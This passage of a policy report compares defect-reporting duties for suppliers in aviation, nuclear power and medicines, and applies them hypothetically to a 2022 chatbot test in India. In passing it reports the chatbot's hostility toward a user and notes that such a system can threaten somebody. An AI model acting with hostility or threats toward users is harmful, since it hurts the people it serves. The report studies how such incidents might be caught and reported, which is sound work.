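### Two workers in Boeing's supply chain

Richard Cuevas was a mechanic for Strom Aviation, a staffing company that sent him to work for Spirit AeroSystems, which built fuselages and other large parts for Boeing. In *Whistleblower warned Boeing of flaws in 787 planes*, Cohen, Goldman and Wallace describe his allegation that workers at Spirit's site in Wichita, Kansas, drilled some holes in the 787's forward pressure bulkhead slightly larger than Boeing's specifications allowed. The bulkhead helps keep the cabin pressurised. Cuevas thought the workers made the holes larger to clear excess paint and save time.

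In October 2023 Cuevas reported this to Boeing's ethics hotline and said he believed Spirit was hiding the problem from Boeing. He alleges that Boeing opened an investigation and alerted Spirit's managers, and that a colleague then said, "we've got a snitch among us." By his account, Spirit dismissed him in March 2024. He complained to the FAA and to the Labor Department's workplace safety agency.

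Boeing replied that it had thoroughly investigated a subcontractor employee's concerns and that its engineers had found no safety problem. It also said it played no part in subcontractors' personnel decisions, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-worker of Boeing subcontractor says reporting 787 issues got him fired*. Spirit said its leaders were looking into the matter and that it would protect employees who came forward. Strom did not respond to reporters. No ruling on either complaint appears to be public.

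Boeing's hotline accepted a report from Cuevas, a mechanic two contracts away from the company, and Boeing investigated it. Shane Jones, who used OpenAI's website, could not be sure that his report had been accepted and investigated. However, Boeing could hardly examine work at Spirit's factory without asking Spirit about it, and a question about particular holes may have been enough to identify Cuevas as the person who had complained about them. His claim that he lost his job for that reason remains an allegation.

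Joshua Dean, a quality auditor at Spirit, had reported a similar fault to his own managers a year earlier. In October 2022 he found badly drilled holes in the aft pressure bulkhead, at the rear of the 737 MAX's cabin. He said the managers did nothing, according to Gates and Rosenblatt's *Whistleblower Josh Dean, of Boeing supplier Spirit AeroSystems, has died*. The Columbian's *With Boeing in hot seat, claims against supplier Spirit AeroSystems take shape* reported that a former colleague later supported his claim to have told them.

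Spirit dismissed Dean in April 2023 for failing to flag a different defect, in the tail fin fittings. Dean said he might have missed it because he was concentrating on the bulkheads. On 23 August, ten months after his report, Boeing announced that it had found the holes. Spirit AeroSystems (2023) acknowledged the problem that day and said it had changed its manufacturing process. It added that Boeing saw no immediate danger to aircraft already in service.

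It is disputed whether Boeing could have known sooner. Investors sued Spirit, accusing it of concealing the defect from them and "apparently from Boeing" (Chappell, *Whistleblower Joshua Dean, who raised concerns about Boeing jets, dies at 45*, 2024). Spirit denied the allegations. The case ended in a $29.2 million settlement, which a judge approved in January 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Spirit Aero Investors’ $29.2 Million Accord Gets Court Nod*, 2026), so the court did not have to decide what Spirit had told Boeing.

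Dean also complained to the FAA, which answered in November 2023 that his allegations "were appropriately addressed under an FAA-approved safety program." Privacy provisions kept the details secret, even from him. His retaliation complaint to the Labor Department was still pending when he died of an infection in April 2024.

Another Spirit inspector, Santiago Paredes, said that a manager ordered him in writing to undercount defects. Michigan Public's *As Boeing looks to buy a key 737 supplier, a whistleblower says* (2024) reports that he was demoted after he objected and got his job back only after appealing to the chief executive. If his account is right, a customer relying on the supplier's own defect figures would have been misled.

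Boeing bought Spirit in December 2025, and NLRB's *Spirit AeroSystems, Inc* (2026), a federal labour case file, lists Spirit as a wholly owned subsidiary. A Spirit employee who reports a badly drilled hole to Boeing is now telling her employer's owner.

### Nuclear power

The nuclear rules, known as Part 21, date from 1977 and bind suppliers directly. A company that sells a safety-related valve to a power plant must itself report a dangerous fault in the valve. So must a company that only inspects or tests the valve, because the rules count those services as part of the component.

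The process starts with a deviation, meaning that something departs from the technical requirements in the purchase contract. The company must then decide whether the deviation could create a "substantial safety hazard", roughly a major loss of protection for the public. Under eCFR's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, these deadlines apply:

- The company must finish its evaluation within 60 days of discovering the deviation, or send the NRC an interim report by then.
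- If it finds a defect, it must inform a director or senior officer within five working days.
- That person must notify the NRC within two days and follow up in writing within 30.
- A supplier that cannot do the evaluation must tell its purchasers within five working days of reaching that conclusion.

The last of these deadlines, like the GDPR's duty on data processors, applies to a company that knows about a fault but not its consequences. For example, a valve maker may learn that a batch of steel was too soft without knowing where each plant installed the valves. The NRC did not set a time limit for such cases until 1991, according to its *Information Notice No. 91-76* (1991).

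The other deadlines allow more time than they appear to. "Discovery" means completing the document that first identifies the deviation, so an inspector mentioning a worry to a colleague does not start the 60 days. After discovery, a company can meet every deadline and still take about ten weeks to tell the NRC of a defect.

Part 21 is also meant to make companies and workers aware that it applies to them. Purchase contracts for safety-related parts must state that it applies. Companies must post the rules and their own procedures where workers can see them, or at least a notice naming the person who takes reports. Such a notice could have helped Jones's managers, who sent him to a network security team.

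A director who knowingly fails to notify the NRC can personally face a civil penalty. Individuals may also contact the NRC directly, and it withholds their identity as far as the law allows. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act prohibits plant operators and their contractors and subcontractors from retaliating against employees who raise safety concerns.

Suppliers of ordinary commercial goods are exempt from the duty to evaluate and report defects. Before a plant can use an off-the-shelf part for a safety purpose, someone must verify that it is suitable, and whoever does so takes on that duty for the part.

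Part 21 may change. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists it among the parts affected by a planned NRC rule on very small reactors.

### Medicines

Once the FDA has approved a drug, the company that holds the approval must report harmful events that are both serious and unexpected. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's current labelling does not list it. The company must report the event even if it doubts that the drug caused it.

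Other companies often make, pack or distribute the drug. If their names are on the label, they have the same duty, but eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* lets them either report to the FDA within 15 calendar days or send their reports to the approval holder within five. The holder's own 15 days start when it receives the report, so the report may take 20 days to reach the FDA, but the FDA gets fewer duplicates.

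A distributor that chooses the second option must report all serious events to the approval holder, including those already on the label, so it does not have to judge which ones are unexpected. This is sensible because the approval holder sees reports from every seller and is more likely to notice a pattern.

Companies that market a drug together usually sign a safety data exchange agreement. It typically sets out who keeps the main database, who reports to each country's regulator and how quickly each partner must inform the other. It can also cover minor side effects that the five-day rule leaves out. These agreements are generally confidential, like the contracts between AI companies, but the legal duty to report applies regardless of their terms.

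A separate rule, eCFR's *Other postmarketing reports*, requires the approval holder to tell the FDA within three working days about certain problems with drugs already in distribution, such as contamination, even if no patient has been harmed.

If the holder fails to make the required reports, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval, ending its sale. This is a serious threat to the holder but not to a distributor, which has no approval to lose. Under the rule, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm, so company lawyers have one less reason to delay it. The rule does not protect an employee who insists on sending a report. Federal law does not appear to have an equivalent of AIR21 for drug company staff, who must rely on more general whistleblower laws.

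### Applying the rules to the Indian test

None of these rules covers AI models, so this report's application of them to the 2022 test is hypothetical. It assumes that Deepa Gupta's complaint of 23 November concerned GPT-4, which Microsoft has not confirmed.

Under the aviation rule, Microsoft would be like an airline and OpenAI would be an "interfacing person", since OpenAI trained the model and could change it. If Microsoft had identified the chatbot's hostility as a hazard, it would have had to tell OpenAI, but the rule sets no deadline. An insult is unlikely to cause anything comparable to an aircraft accident, so a version of the rule for AI would need a broader definition of a hazard. Microsoft would also have had to investigate a report that its staff had bypassed one of its safety controls, although the missing review would not itself be a hazard. An engineer could have filed that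 report confidentially.

The nuclear rule, Part 21, fits less well because it mainly covers faults that a supplier finds. OpenAI would be the supplier and Microsoft the purchaser. If OpenAI had found a fault and could not tell how it would affect Bing, it would have had five working days to warn Microsoft. But the complaints in India went to Microsoft, and the rule requires a purchaser to report a defect to the regulator but not to the supplier.

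Under these deadlines, if Microsoft had documented the complaint on the day Gupta posted it and found a reportable defect, it would have had to tell a regulator by about 29 January 2023, nine days before the new Bing's launch. But the complaint apparently got no further than a support agent, so the reporting period would probably never have started.

Under the medicines rule, OpenAI would be the approval holder and Microsoft a company named on the label. If Gupta had suffered serious harm, Microsoft would have had to tell OpenAI by 28 November, two days before ChatGPT launched. Microsoft would have had to pass on a complaint about rudeness alone only if a safety agreement between the two companies required it.

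The medical comparison has a further difficulty because the model was not yet on sale. A company generally needs clearance from the FDA and an ethics committee, as well as the patients' informed consent, before it tries an unapproved drug on people. These checks are the nearest equivalent to the joint review that Microsoft skipped.

### Adapting the rules to AI

All three rules depend on a licence or approval. The FDA, for example, knows which company holds the approval for a drug and can stop that company from selling it. Most governments do not license AI models, so they have nothing similar to withdraw. A law could make the developer responsible, but Microsoft may fine-tune an OpenAI model and add its own filters. OpenAI could then reasonably object to answering for behaviour that it did not produce and might not be able to reproduce.

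The nuclear exemption for off-the-shelf parts offers one answer. A general-purpose model is somewhat like an ordinary valve in that its maker cannot foresee every use. Whoever adapts the model to a particular product could take over the duty to evaluate and report faults. Developers would probably welcome this, but partners would have good reason to resist it, since they cannot fully check a model whose training data they have not seen.

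Companies would also find it harder to write an agreed definition of a fault for AI. A valve either meets its contract specification or does not, whereas a chatbot can behave well a thousand times and then threaten somebody. AI incident laws already list serious outcomes, as medicine does. Such lists are easier to apply, but the Indian test would not have triggered them.

A duty to report the test itself would be easier to define. A partner could be required to tell the developer whenever it gives users an unreleased model, preferably beforehand and no more than five days afterward. Staff would need to check only the model version and the start date, not judge how dangerous the model was. Microsoft might object that this would reveal its product plans to OpenAI, which also sells a chatbot. The notice could leave out most of those plans, but it would almost certainly reveal that a test was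 under way.

The nuclear and medicines rules also require reports to a regulator, which matters when both companies want a launch to go ahead. NRC staff can also inspect a supplier's records. An AI regulator would need similar powers and enough technical staff to understand what it received, and the EU's AI Office comes closest to being such a regulator.
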